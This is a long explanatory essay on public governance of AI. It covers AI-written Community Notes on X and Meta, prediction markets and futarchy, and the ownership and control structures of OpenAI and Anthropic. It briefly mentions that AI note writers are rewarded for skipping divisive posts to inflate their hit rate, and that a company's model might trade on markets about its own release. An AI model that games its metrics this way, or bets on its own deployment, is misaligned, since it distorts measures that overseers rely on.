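Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, though people still do all the rating. An AI writer first has to pass automatic checks on 50 notes, including one that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all its notes. A writer with 15 Helpful and 5 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500.

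Li and Bakker, both at MIT, ran one such writer for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Fewer of the AI's notes became Helpful (13% against 18%), but this comparison favored the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human note usually came first and collected more ratings, and the formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

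The paper concludes that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, the AI's estimated advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

In June 2026, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. It saves ratings by predicting which posts are likely to get a Helpful note, discarding weak drafts and deleting notes that get poor early ratings. The number of notes reaching Helpful status each day has grown by 86% since AI systems began writing notes. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a Helpful note. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but perhaps nobody would have written one for many of those posts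 anyway.

The system therefore produces more notes, faster, but it gives AI writers a strong incentive to skip posts on which left and right will disagree. Skipping them is the easiest way to raise a hit rate, and a writer that goes from 10% to 20% gets ten times the allowance. Human contributors can still write about those posts, and 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal.

The main AI writer, Community Writer, could also be biased, because it uses versions of Grok, the AI model from the company that owns X. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Elon Musk, who controls that company, has said he worked to make Grok "less woke". Raters can reject a slanted note, but they can't rate a note that the model didn't write. X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, which makes bias easier to find, and the writer works under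 the same quotas as its competitors. It would still be healthier if several independent writers shared the work.

AI also can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. Renée DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes building a bot that writes notes on rumours about US elections. Opening hours at polling stations are easy to check, but when a new video of a ballot worker doing something odd starts to spread, there may be no reliable account of what happened. She also found that raters may not approve a correction even if it is accurate and neutral.

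### Meta's version

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its professional fact-checkers with community notes, starting in the United States. Meta's system is based on X's open-source algorithm and runs on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In September 2025 Meta said that about 6% of proposed notes were published.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, examined plans to expand the programme worldwide and advised against introducing it in certain countries. Meta had published only about 900 notes in the first six months, according to The Decoder. Over the same period in the EU, fact-checkers' work led Meta to label about 35 million Facebook posts. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. Meta could also reduce a post's reach after a fact-checker rated it false, but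 a note does not affect reach.

In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. According to AFP's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine*, Meta said that 1.4 million people were taking part in the United States, and that notes there now outnumbered fact-checks and often appeared sooner. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Notes could still outnumber fact-checks if volunteers write many of them on other posts.

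AFP's news director told his own agency that notes work only when contributors can draw on professional fact-checking. He has an interest in the matter because AFP earns money from Meta's fact-checking programme. But Zhao and Naaman, whom Miller and colleagues cite, also found that notes on common false claims tend to build on professional work. If Meta stops paying for fact-checking, the volunteers who write its notes may have less to cite.

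### An open rule with an owner

The main strength of Community Notes is that outsiders can check it. X publishes the code and the data, and says that its teams cannot edit notes. Chuai and colleagues ran the published code themselves to calculate scores. If X secretly promoted or hid a note, somebody could probably tell by rerunning the code. None of the consultations by AI companies allows a comparable check, because participants can't reproduce the steps that turned their answers into a rule.

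Publishing the rule and the data makes tampering visible, but X can still change the rule openly. X decides who may rate, where the thresholds lie and whether to keep releasing the data. The results are binding only as long as X chooses to run the system this way, and no outside body could make it continue. This matters more because Musk's own posts also need checking. DiResta writes that he frequently amplifies election conspiracy theories.

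X could reduce this dependence fairly easily, for example by announcing changes to the formula some weeks in advance and publishing how many existing notes would gain or lose their status. Letting an independent body veto changes would do more, but X would have little reason to agree unless a regulator or its advertisers insisted.

### Could the same rule settle questions of value?

Because the formula does not depend on facts, it would work equally well on proposals for a tax or for the rules of an AI model. It would find the proposals with support from both ends of the scale.

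Subtracting viewpoint makes sense for a question of fact, because a person's politics shouldn't affect their judgment of whether a photograph is genuine. But a decision about how much risk to accept from a new AI model should largely reflect people's viewpoints. A formula that subtracts them would leave only the statements that nobody minds, much as the 2023 public constitution for Claude ended up without a position on liberty and the common good. X has not tried to use notes to decide such questions, and its automatic check on notes by AI writers screens out those that express opinions.

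The other difficulty is deciding what happens when people don't agree. When raters can't agree on a note, X shows the post without one, which is tolerable for most posts. When a government or company can't agree on a policy, it continues whatever it was doing before. If a developer needed support from both sides before it could restrict a model, a determined minority on either side could keep the model unrestricted. Requiring the same support before release would let that minority block the release. Someone has to choose the default before the formula is applied, because the formula doesn't determine it.

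The rule could still be useful at an earlier stage. An assembly with 500 public submissions could use it to find the 20 with the widest support and those that divide its members most sharply. It could then adopt the widely supported ones quickly and spend its time on the divisive ones. Each member would need to rate many submissions, because the formula can estimate a person's viewpoint only from their past ratings.

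## Prediction markets and government by betting

A *prediction market* is a market in contracts that pay out according to a future event. A contract might pay $1 if a bill becomes law by June and nothing otherwise, and its price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposes using such forecasts to govern through *futarchy*, in which people vote on what they want and bet on what will bring it about. Futarchy uses people's viewpoints to set goals and the market only to answer factual questions, whereas the Community Notes formula subtracts those viewpoints.

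### Voting on values

In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that speculators bet on how each proposed policy would change it. A proposal would become law when betting prices clearly indicate that it would raise expected welfare. The result would be binding, unlike the results of Taiwan's online consultations or OpenAI's surveys.

Hanson complains that countries often adopt harmful policies even though some people understood the harm beforehand. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a system for aggregating values with one for aggregating information, and he would replace only the second. He would use a market instead of putting experts in charge, because experts might serve themselves. In a market, people judge their own expertise, and those who overrate it lose money. This is a clever way to identify competent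 people, but a nurse with $50 to spare will move a price less than a hedge fund does, even if she knows more.

Hanson thinks that gross domestic product may be a good enough measure of welfare to start with, and that representatives could add health, leisure, inequality and the environment. *Issues with Futarchy* doubts that a society could agree on a coherent measure at all. Another critic fears that focusing on one value would treat people as purely economic creatures. Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that futarchy doesn't assume this, and he is right, since one index can include many things. But somebody has to decide how much income a year of healthy life is worth, and Arrow's theorem applies to that choice as much as to any other.

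The Collective Intelligence Project lists prediction markets among its tools for value elicitation, and hopes they can help with both forecasts and preferences. Hanson separates the two more cleanly, using markets only for forecasts. A price may show what people expect a policy to do, but a trader who hates the policy can still profit by betting that it will work.

### When a price is a probability

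Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 40 cents, and you think the event has a 60% chance. You expect to make 20 cents on each contract, so you buy, and your buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the price is too high can profit by selling. When nobody wants to trade further, the price roughly summarizes what the traders believe.

Such prices have a good forecasting record. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, cites markets at Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts 6 times out of 8, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, which were closer to US presidential election results than major opinion polls in 451 out of 591 comparisons (76%). Beating the polls is easier than it looks, because a poll records how people would vote today, whereas a trader can adjust for what usually happens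 before election day. The 591 comparisons also come from only a few elections.

A price can differ from what traders believe if they dislike risk. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the adjustment. If a trader thinks outcome *i* has probability *πᵢ*, and an extra dollar would be worth *u′(mᵢ)* to her in that outcome, the price at which she neither buys nor sells is

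$$p_i = \frac{\pi_i\,u'(m_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,u'(m_j)}$$

Suppose she believes there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would halve her wealth and make an extra dollar worth twice as much to her. Her price is (0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18 cents. She would therefore buy the contract as insurance at 15 cents, even though she puts the chance at only 10%. Prices on catastrophic risks may be too high for this reason. For the very worst risks, such as human extinction, they may be far too low, because nobody would be alive to collect.

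A long wait for the payout also lowers a contract's price. If savings earn 4% a year and the market pays no interest, a contract with a 95% chance of paying $1 in four years is worth 81 cents today.

Traders bet on how someone will settle the question, and that decision may differ from what happened. At the exchange Kalshi, according to *Mantic Monday*, a staff member decides whether an event met the conditions. Its competitor Polymarket lets owners of a cryptocurrency vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. This rewards voters for predicting each other's votes, which usually leads them to the truth but might not when the question is ambiguous.

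### A market that works with one trader

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for larger trials. One was DAGGRE, a market on foreign events that ran from September 2011 to May 2013. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2013) report in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that it had about 300 users a month and about 100 open questions at a time. They planned a successor on science and technology, SciCast, with about 3,000 users and 1,000 questions. DAGGRE paid its users $3,000 a month, apparently in total, but nothing extra for accuracy, so it could not test Hanson's claim that the prospect of losing money deters ill-informed people from betting.

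Both designs had about three users for every question. An ordinary market would struggle with so few, because each buyer needs a seller who happens to be interested in the same question. Hanson's solution is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, in which a computer program always offers to trade and a patron covers its losses. For a question with *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares already sold, each paying $1 if correct, the cost function is

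$$C(y,n) = b\,\ln\!\left(e^{y/b} + e^{n/b}\right)$$

and the price of "yes" is

$$p = \frac{e^{y/b}}{e^{y/b} + e^{n/b}}$$

A trader pays the amount by which her purchase raises *C*. The patron chooses *b*, which controls how slowly the price moves.

With *b* = 100 and no shares sold, the price is 0.50 and *C* is 100 × ln 2 = 69.3. A trader who buys 50 "yes" shares raises *C* to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.4, so she pays $28.1, and the price rises to 0.62. She collects $50 if the event happens, for a profit of $21.9, and loses her $28.1 if it doesn't. If she thinks the chance is 62%, she should stop there, because any further share would cost more than she expects it to pay.

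If a second trader thinks 50% was right, he can buy 50 "no" shares for $21.9, which returns the price to 0.50. The patron has now collected $50 and owes $50 whatever happens. The patron's loss depends only on the starting and final prices, not on how many people trade in between. If the price starts at 0.50, the patron can lose at most *b* × ln 2, which happens when traders become certain of the correct answer.

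| *b* | Cost of 50 "yes" shares | New price | Patron's greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $31.0 | 0.73 | $34.7 |
| 100 | $28.1 | 0.62 | $69.3 |
| 1,000 | $25.3 | 0.51 | $693.1 |

*LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* describes *b* as a measure of a question's importance, since a larger *b* gives people more reason to investigate the question. The essay also points out that the patron pays for information that everyone can then see. That is a reason for a public body to pay for markets on AI risks.

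### Release or delay

Suppose an AI company must decide whether to release a model now or delay it for six months. An elected panel first defines an index from 0 to 100, with points for medical uses and lower prices and deductions for fraud and accidents. Auditors will calculate the index two years later. The company then opens two markets, one for "release" and one for "delay". In each, a contract pays one cent per index point if the company makes that choice, and traders get their money back if it doesn't.

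If the release contract trades at 62 cents and the delay contract at 58, traders expect an index of 62 after a release and 58 after a delay, so the company releases the model. A trader who bought a release contract at 62 cents gains 8 cents if the index turns out to be 70. Since Hanson's rule requires a clear difference, the panel should also decide beforehand whether four points are enough.

Hanson proved an advantage of the logarithmic rule, which is that a bet on one event given another leaves the estimated probability of the second event unchanged. For example, someone who bets that a release would lead to fraud does not change the estimated chance of a release. A single market can also cover every combination of events without raising the patron's maximum loss, although calculating the prices can become very hard.

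### What a decision reveals

The company needs to know what a release would cause, but the prices estimate what will happen if there is a release, which can be different. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy in 2015, and the blogger Dynomight has argued it most forcefully, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Similarly, people with high vitamin D levels die at lower rates, but largely because they are also richer, thinner and healthier, so the difference is weak evidence of what a vitamin pill would do.

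Suppose the AI company runs private safety tests and uses the two markets only for advice. Traders know the company will release the model unless the tests find a serious fault.

| Test result | Chance | Index after release | Index after delay | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No serious fault | 50% | 80 | 85 | Releases |
| Serious fault | 50% | 20 | 60 | Delays |

Delay is better in both rows, with an average of 72.5 against 50 for release. But the release contract is worth 80 cents and the delay contract only 60, because a release would reveal that the tests went well and a delay would reveal a fault. Anyone who read the prices as advice would therefore release the model.

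Hanson has discussed this problem, which he calls *decision selection bias*, since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he works through a similar case, in which prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, and shows that prices still favour the right choice under most of the other patterns he tried. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices lack. That reassurance may not apply to AI companies, which know far more about their unreleased models than any outsider does.

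His main remedies are to let the market decide, or to let insiders trade so that prices include what they know. Dynomight replies that letting the market decide isn't enough, and illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel all bets on the other. If traders may learn the truth about B before the market closes, they should pay more for B than for A, because if B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and they will get their money back.

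Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money platform Manifold, ran this as a real market in which the truth about coin B would be revealed a day before trading closed. Traders bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. The experiment confirmed the prediction, but the bias did no damage in this version because everyone knew what B was by closing time, and the final prices indicated the right coin.

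Dynomight then proposed a version in which it does cause harm. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the organiser reveals the truth about B, so half the time the decision comes first. If traders expect B to win when that happens, a bet on B goes ahead in that half and in the 59% of the other half when B turns out to be the heads coin. B lands heads in 59% of all cases, so a contract on B is worth 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, and the market selects the slightly worse coin. The loss can be much bigger than one percentage point, because by the same arithmetic a coin with only a 45% chance of being the heads coin would trade at 62 cents and still be chosen over coin A.

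Changing the payouts cannot fix this. Two traders might agree about everything that would follow if the bet went ahead, and disagree only about what would follow if the market cancelled it. Any payout rule that refunds cancelled bets gives them the same expected return, so they bid the same amount and the price cannot reflect their disagreement. Dynomight still favours more conditional markets, as long as people treat them like any other observational statistics.

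### Repairs

Hanson accepts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. His remedy is to announce the moment of decision just before it comes. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can hold a fresh market at each possible moment with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. This is a good answer for coins, and a company could follow it by publishing its test results, opening the market afterwards and deciding at a fixed hour.

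*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias would survive even then. Its example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which costs more than it is worth. Suppose good times (welfare of 100) and bad times (welfare of 50) are equally likely, and the statue lowers welfare by 5. If traders think the market approves such statues in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones, they expect welfare of 85 with the statue (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 5) and 60 without it. The market approves the harmful project because approval is a sign of good times.

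This argument is probably overstated. Approval can signal prosperity only if traders learn something from it, and at the moment of decision they can all see the prices that determine it. The argument is stronger earlier, while information is still arriving, or when traders know very different things. The essay also cites a study of conditional markets at Ford, where traders bet on whether particular car features would interest customers if Ford tested them. Features trading at low prices did even worse than their prices implied. Selection bias could explain that, but Ford may also have cancelled some of these markets instead of settling them.

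Hanson also suggests rejecting, by lottery, about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt. This works best for a proposal that is almost sure to pass, because only the lottery could then stop it. If a proposal has an even chance of passing, nearly all rejections would be ordinary ones, so a rejection would still reveal something. Hanson acknowledges that the lottery also doesn't correct the estimate of what would happen if the proposal were adopted.

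A stricter scheme settles bets only when a lottery has made the decision, and refunds them otherwise. This gives causal estimates but makes manipulation cheap. In an example from the essay on parasitism, a lottery decides 1% of cases by choosing between two contractors, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A bad contractor that props up its own price would win the contract by manipulation 79% of the time, but its bets would be settled only 0.5% of the time. It could stake about 158 times the contract's value and still expect to profit. An honest trader betting against it would have to tie up similar sums for the same small chance of a payout, unless the organiser let traders use the same money in hundreds of markets at once.

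Lotteries also require the decision-maker's consent. A discussion under *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* gives the example of someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them but cannot commit Apple to a lottery. Similarly, an AI company could randomise its own release but not a competitor's response.

### Futarchy in use

Some cryptocurrency projects already govern themselves this way. Butter's *Futarchy today* (2024) gives MetaDAO as the example of *token-price futarchy*, which measures welfare by the price of the project's own token. If a proposal asks for money from the common fund, traders can buy the token in a "pass" market or a "fail" market. If the token trades at $1.05 in the "pass" market and $1.00 in the "fail" market, the proposal passes and the trades in the "fail" market are void.

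The token price's great advantage is that nobody has to argue about how to measure it. But *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can make the token trade higher in the "pass" market without creating matching value for its holders. The essay concludes that people must screen proposals first, which gives the screeners some of the power meant for the market. Butter prefers to measure a project's results directly and planned markets based on such results with the crypto projects Uniswap and Optimism, partly to avoid a contest in which traders guess what other traders will like.

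Token prices also don't measure effects on people who don't own the token. A company that used its share price in the same way would release an AI model whenever shareholders expected to gain, even if other people bore most of the risk. Hanson's original proposal avoids this by having elected representatives define welfare.

Manifold's users also used a market to play rock-paper-scissors. An opponent called Tumbles fixed each move in advance, traders bet on which reply would help Manifold win the series, and Manifold played the option with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3. Someone choosing at random would win such a series half the time, so this is hardly evidence that futarchy works, though it shows that people can run a futarchy without confusion.

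### Forecasts of AI progress

Prediction markets about releasing an AI model would depend on traders' ability to predict what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert in its survey was substantially underestimating AI progress.

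A scoring rule measures the size of such mistakes. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that a model will pass a certain test this year, another gives 40%, and the model passes. With *b* = 100, the logarithmic rule pays the second expert 100 × ln(0.4 / 0.1), or about $139, more than the first. A single surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Ten surprises may not be much stronger evidence if they all result from the same improvement in the underlying models. Still, forecasters who keep erring in the same direction have reason to adjust their next forecast.

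Betting would correct the experts' error only if some traders knew better and had the money to act on it. If traders underestimated progress too, they would expect a model's release to bring less medical benefit and less harm from misuse, so the market could be either too cautious about release or not cautious enough.

Test scores arrive within months, while the effects that a welfare index would have to include may take years to appear. Open platforms such as Metaculus collect forecasts of when general AI will arrive, but nobody can fully score them until it does, and the arrival date will depend on how general AI is defined. A good record on short-term questions is useful evidence that a forecaster will do well on long-term ones, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

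AI systems can make forecasts too, and the scoring rule pays them the same as people for equal accuracy. They could keep thousands of small markets active that people would not bother to trade in. But if most of them used the same model, their agreement would be little more informative than a single forecast. A company's model might also trade on questions about its own release.

### Insiders and manipulators

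Stock exchanges try to keep insiders from trading on what they know, whereas Hanson wants them to trade in decision markets. An engineer who has seen a failed safety test would sell release contracts, and the price would fall before the public knew why. The lower price helps whoever has to decide, but other traders lose money to her and may stop trading. The patron's subsidy can offset some of their losses. Insiders who can affect the outcome are a worse problem. A director might bet heavily in one market and then vote for whichever decision makes the bet pay. Companies should let engineers trade under their own names with a limit on the stakes, and bar anyone with a vote on the decision from trading.

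Hanson expects other traders to correct manipulation because they can profit from a distorted price. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* calls this "just completely false" and cites an experiment on Manifold. The scoring rule's arithmetic suggests that market size matters most. Suppose the true chance is 50% and a manipulator buys 50 "yes" shares to raise the price to 0.62. She pays $28.10 for shares worth $25 on average, so the distortion costs her about $3.

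With *b* at $1 million, the same distortion would cost about $31,000, and the patron would risk up to $693,000. A company that stood to earn $100 million from an early release would gladly pay that. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but they need time, so a purchase in the last minute is the most dangerous. Hanson would average prices over a short, announced period and pay more for information just before that period begins. A market on a decision this valuable would also need a much larger subsidy, which should come from someone other than the company.

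## Who controls an AI company

An AI company decides for itself whether to release a model or train a bigger one, whatever a public vote or a betting market recommends. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The second half of the Collective Intelligence Project's programme was to change who holds these powers and who receives the profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to do this, and both have since had to make decisions that tested their arrangements.

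### Capping what investors can earn

CIP worried that AI might produce enormous profits, which an ordinary startup would pass on to its shareholders. For its first pilot, it planned to finance its capped-returns company, the "CI Corporation", with a mix of philanthropic, public and private money, and was working on the legal and licensing changes the company would need. CIP's review of 2025 does not mention the project. OpenAI had already tried the idea on a large scale when it capped its investors' returns in 2019.

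Under a cap, an investor who puts in *I* dollars, and whose share of the profits comes to *V*, receives

$$\min(V,\ kI)$$

where *k* is the highest multiple allowed. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, set *k* at 100 for its first investors, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The table compares this with a stricter cap of 10 for someone who invests $10 million.

| Investor's share of the profits | She keeps, with a cap of 100 | Nonprofit gets | She keeps, with a cap of 10 | Nonprofit gets |
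|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing | $50 million | nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing | $100 million | $400 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $100 million | $4.9 billion |

Capping returns at 100 times the investment matters only if the investment would otherwise return more than that. Until then, the investor has the same reasons to push for growth as any other shareholder.

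A cap on a shareholder's returns can make her less willing to take risks as she nears the limit. Suppose her stake is already worth $1 billion, and a hasty release has an even chance of tripling that value or destroying it. Without a cap, the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, so she may well favour it. With a $1 billion cap, it is worth only $500 million on average, so she would rather wait. This effect may matter more for safety than where the money above the cap goes.

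However, with the cap, the nonprofit has the incentive to gamble instead. It gets nothing if the stake stays at $1 billion, but has an even chance of $2 billion if the company gambles. The arrangement therefore depends on the nonprofit's directors caring about more than its income.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit also controlled the company. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity campaigned for his return. Five days after his dismissal he was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned.

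None of these groups had a right to overrule the board, but they could leave it with little to govern. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and most of the staff threatened to leave. If they had left, the board would still have had formal control of the company, but the company would have had few researchers.

Microsoft would have achieved less with its money if OpenAI's employees had not threatened to leave, so the New York Times gave them too little credit when it concluded that "AI belongs to the capitalists now". The board also gave no detailed public explanation at the time, so outsiders who might have supported it had little basis for doing so.

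### What OpenAI's foundation kept

In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the profit cap and turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted, the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety, the company's directors must consider only its mission.

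These are strong powers, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect. A director who had approved a release at the company might then have to overrule herself at the Foundation. Investors now gain from every extra dollar of profit, so the investor in the example would again favour the hasty release. As a large shareholder, the Foundation also has a financial reason to favour it.

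The public's main formal influence came through the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities and negotiated conditions before OpenAI's restructuring. They can insist that a charity keeps to its purpose, but it is not their job to decide how much risk OpenAI should take in training a model.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. According to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told investors and customers alarmed by OpenAI's 2023 crisis that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He based this assurance on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of Anthropic's directors.

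Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains the trust's design in terms of *externalities*, the costs or benefits of a transaction for people who had no part in it. A customer can negotiate price and terms with Anthropic, but a person harmed by someone else's misuse of a model has no contract to negotiate. She also cannot elect, remove or sue the directors, because company law reserves those powers for stockholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may consider her interests, but that status alone does not make them accountable to her.

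Anthropic created the trust to fill this gap. It is a *purpose trust*, which trustees manage for a goal instead of for named beneficiaries. The trustees have no stake in Anthropic's profits, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. In 2023 they could elect one of five directors, and Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. It kept that promise in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now held a majority. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the trust four of the seven seats, in which case one vacancy among the four would leave the board evenly split.

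Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only original trustee left at Anthropic's trust. UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies, leaving one of the five seats empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who had joined in January, was no longer listed.

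None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic listed it first among the original trustees' areas of expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance expertise may be enough for choosing directors, and a former central banker knows something about independence under pressure. But the trustees also need to notice if executives understate a technical danger, and without a specialist they would depend on someone else to interpret the test results.

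The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have broad but incomplete access to company information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who were Anthropic's outside lawyers when it designed the trust, describe the arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, and they receive advance notice of certain major decisions. The company can, for example, withhold confidential customer information or refuse a request whose cost clearly outweighs its benefit to the trust.

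The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. It would have to elect directors willing to do it, which would take longer than OpenAI's board took to dismiss its chief executive in 2023. The delay might let investors and staff object before a dismissal rather than after, but they could still threaten to leave. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

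### Who can overrule the trustees

The trustees and the board could originally amend the arrangement together without the stockholders' consent. According to Morley and colleagues, they have needed that consent since the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of directors. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement, and the required share has grown as the trust has gained power. Anthropic calls this stockholder power a "failsafe" because the design is an experiment and may turn out badly.

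A failsafe is sensible in an experiment, but it also gives investors a way out if the trust ever costs them a lot of money, as the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected. How serious this objection is depends on the size of the supermajority. A few large investors might have enough votes to make the change if the threshold were 60%, but if it were 90%, anyone with slightly more than a tenth of the votes could block it.

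The trust agreement also expressly gives the power to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. This is weaker than OpenAI's arrangement in one respect, because an elected attorney general can defend a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. If Anthropic's trustees neglected the public, the parties with this express power would be the ones whose influence the trust was meant to balance.

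Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
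| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Some special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |

The co-founders own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But the Class F share gives them a majority of votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can direct it.

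The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic justifies its founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but thezvi reads the version that Anthropic filed publicly in October as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so the arrangement at least favours people willing to give money away.

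The structure therefore protects well against a hostile takeover or an impatient hedge fund. It protects much less against the founders changing their minds, because they run the company the trust oversees and hold much of the power to override the trust.

This should change when most of the founders have left and the Class F share expires. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third elected each year, so nobody could quickly replace the whole board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that large American companies have mostly moved the other way, towards electing every director annually. In thezvi's reading, the trust would then run Anthropic, but only well after the company expects AI to have transformed the world.

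Because of the trust's majority, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The trust was meant to make the board less dependent on insiders, but its majority has made it easier for an insider to help choose directors.

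### Promises under pressure

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind. itbb writes in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that Anthropic employees repeatedly told one critic that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses when he sailed past the sirens.

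In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A respectable argument for the change is that if the more careful developer stops and the others continue, the less careful ones may end up ahead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the pledge mattered most when it would be hard to keep.

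Ulysses told his crew to ignore him if he begged for release, but Anthropic's original policy let its board approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees could object to a change but not veto it. The public had no vote on making or dropping the pledge.

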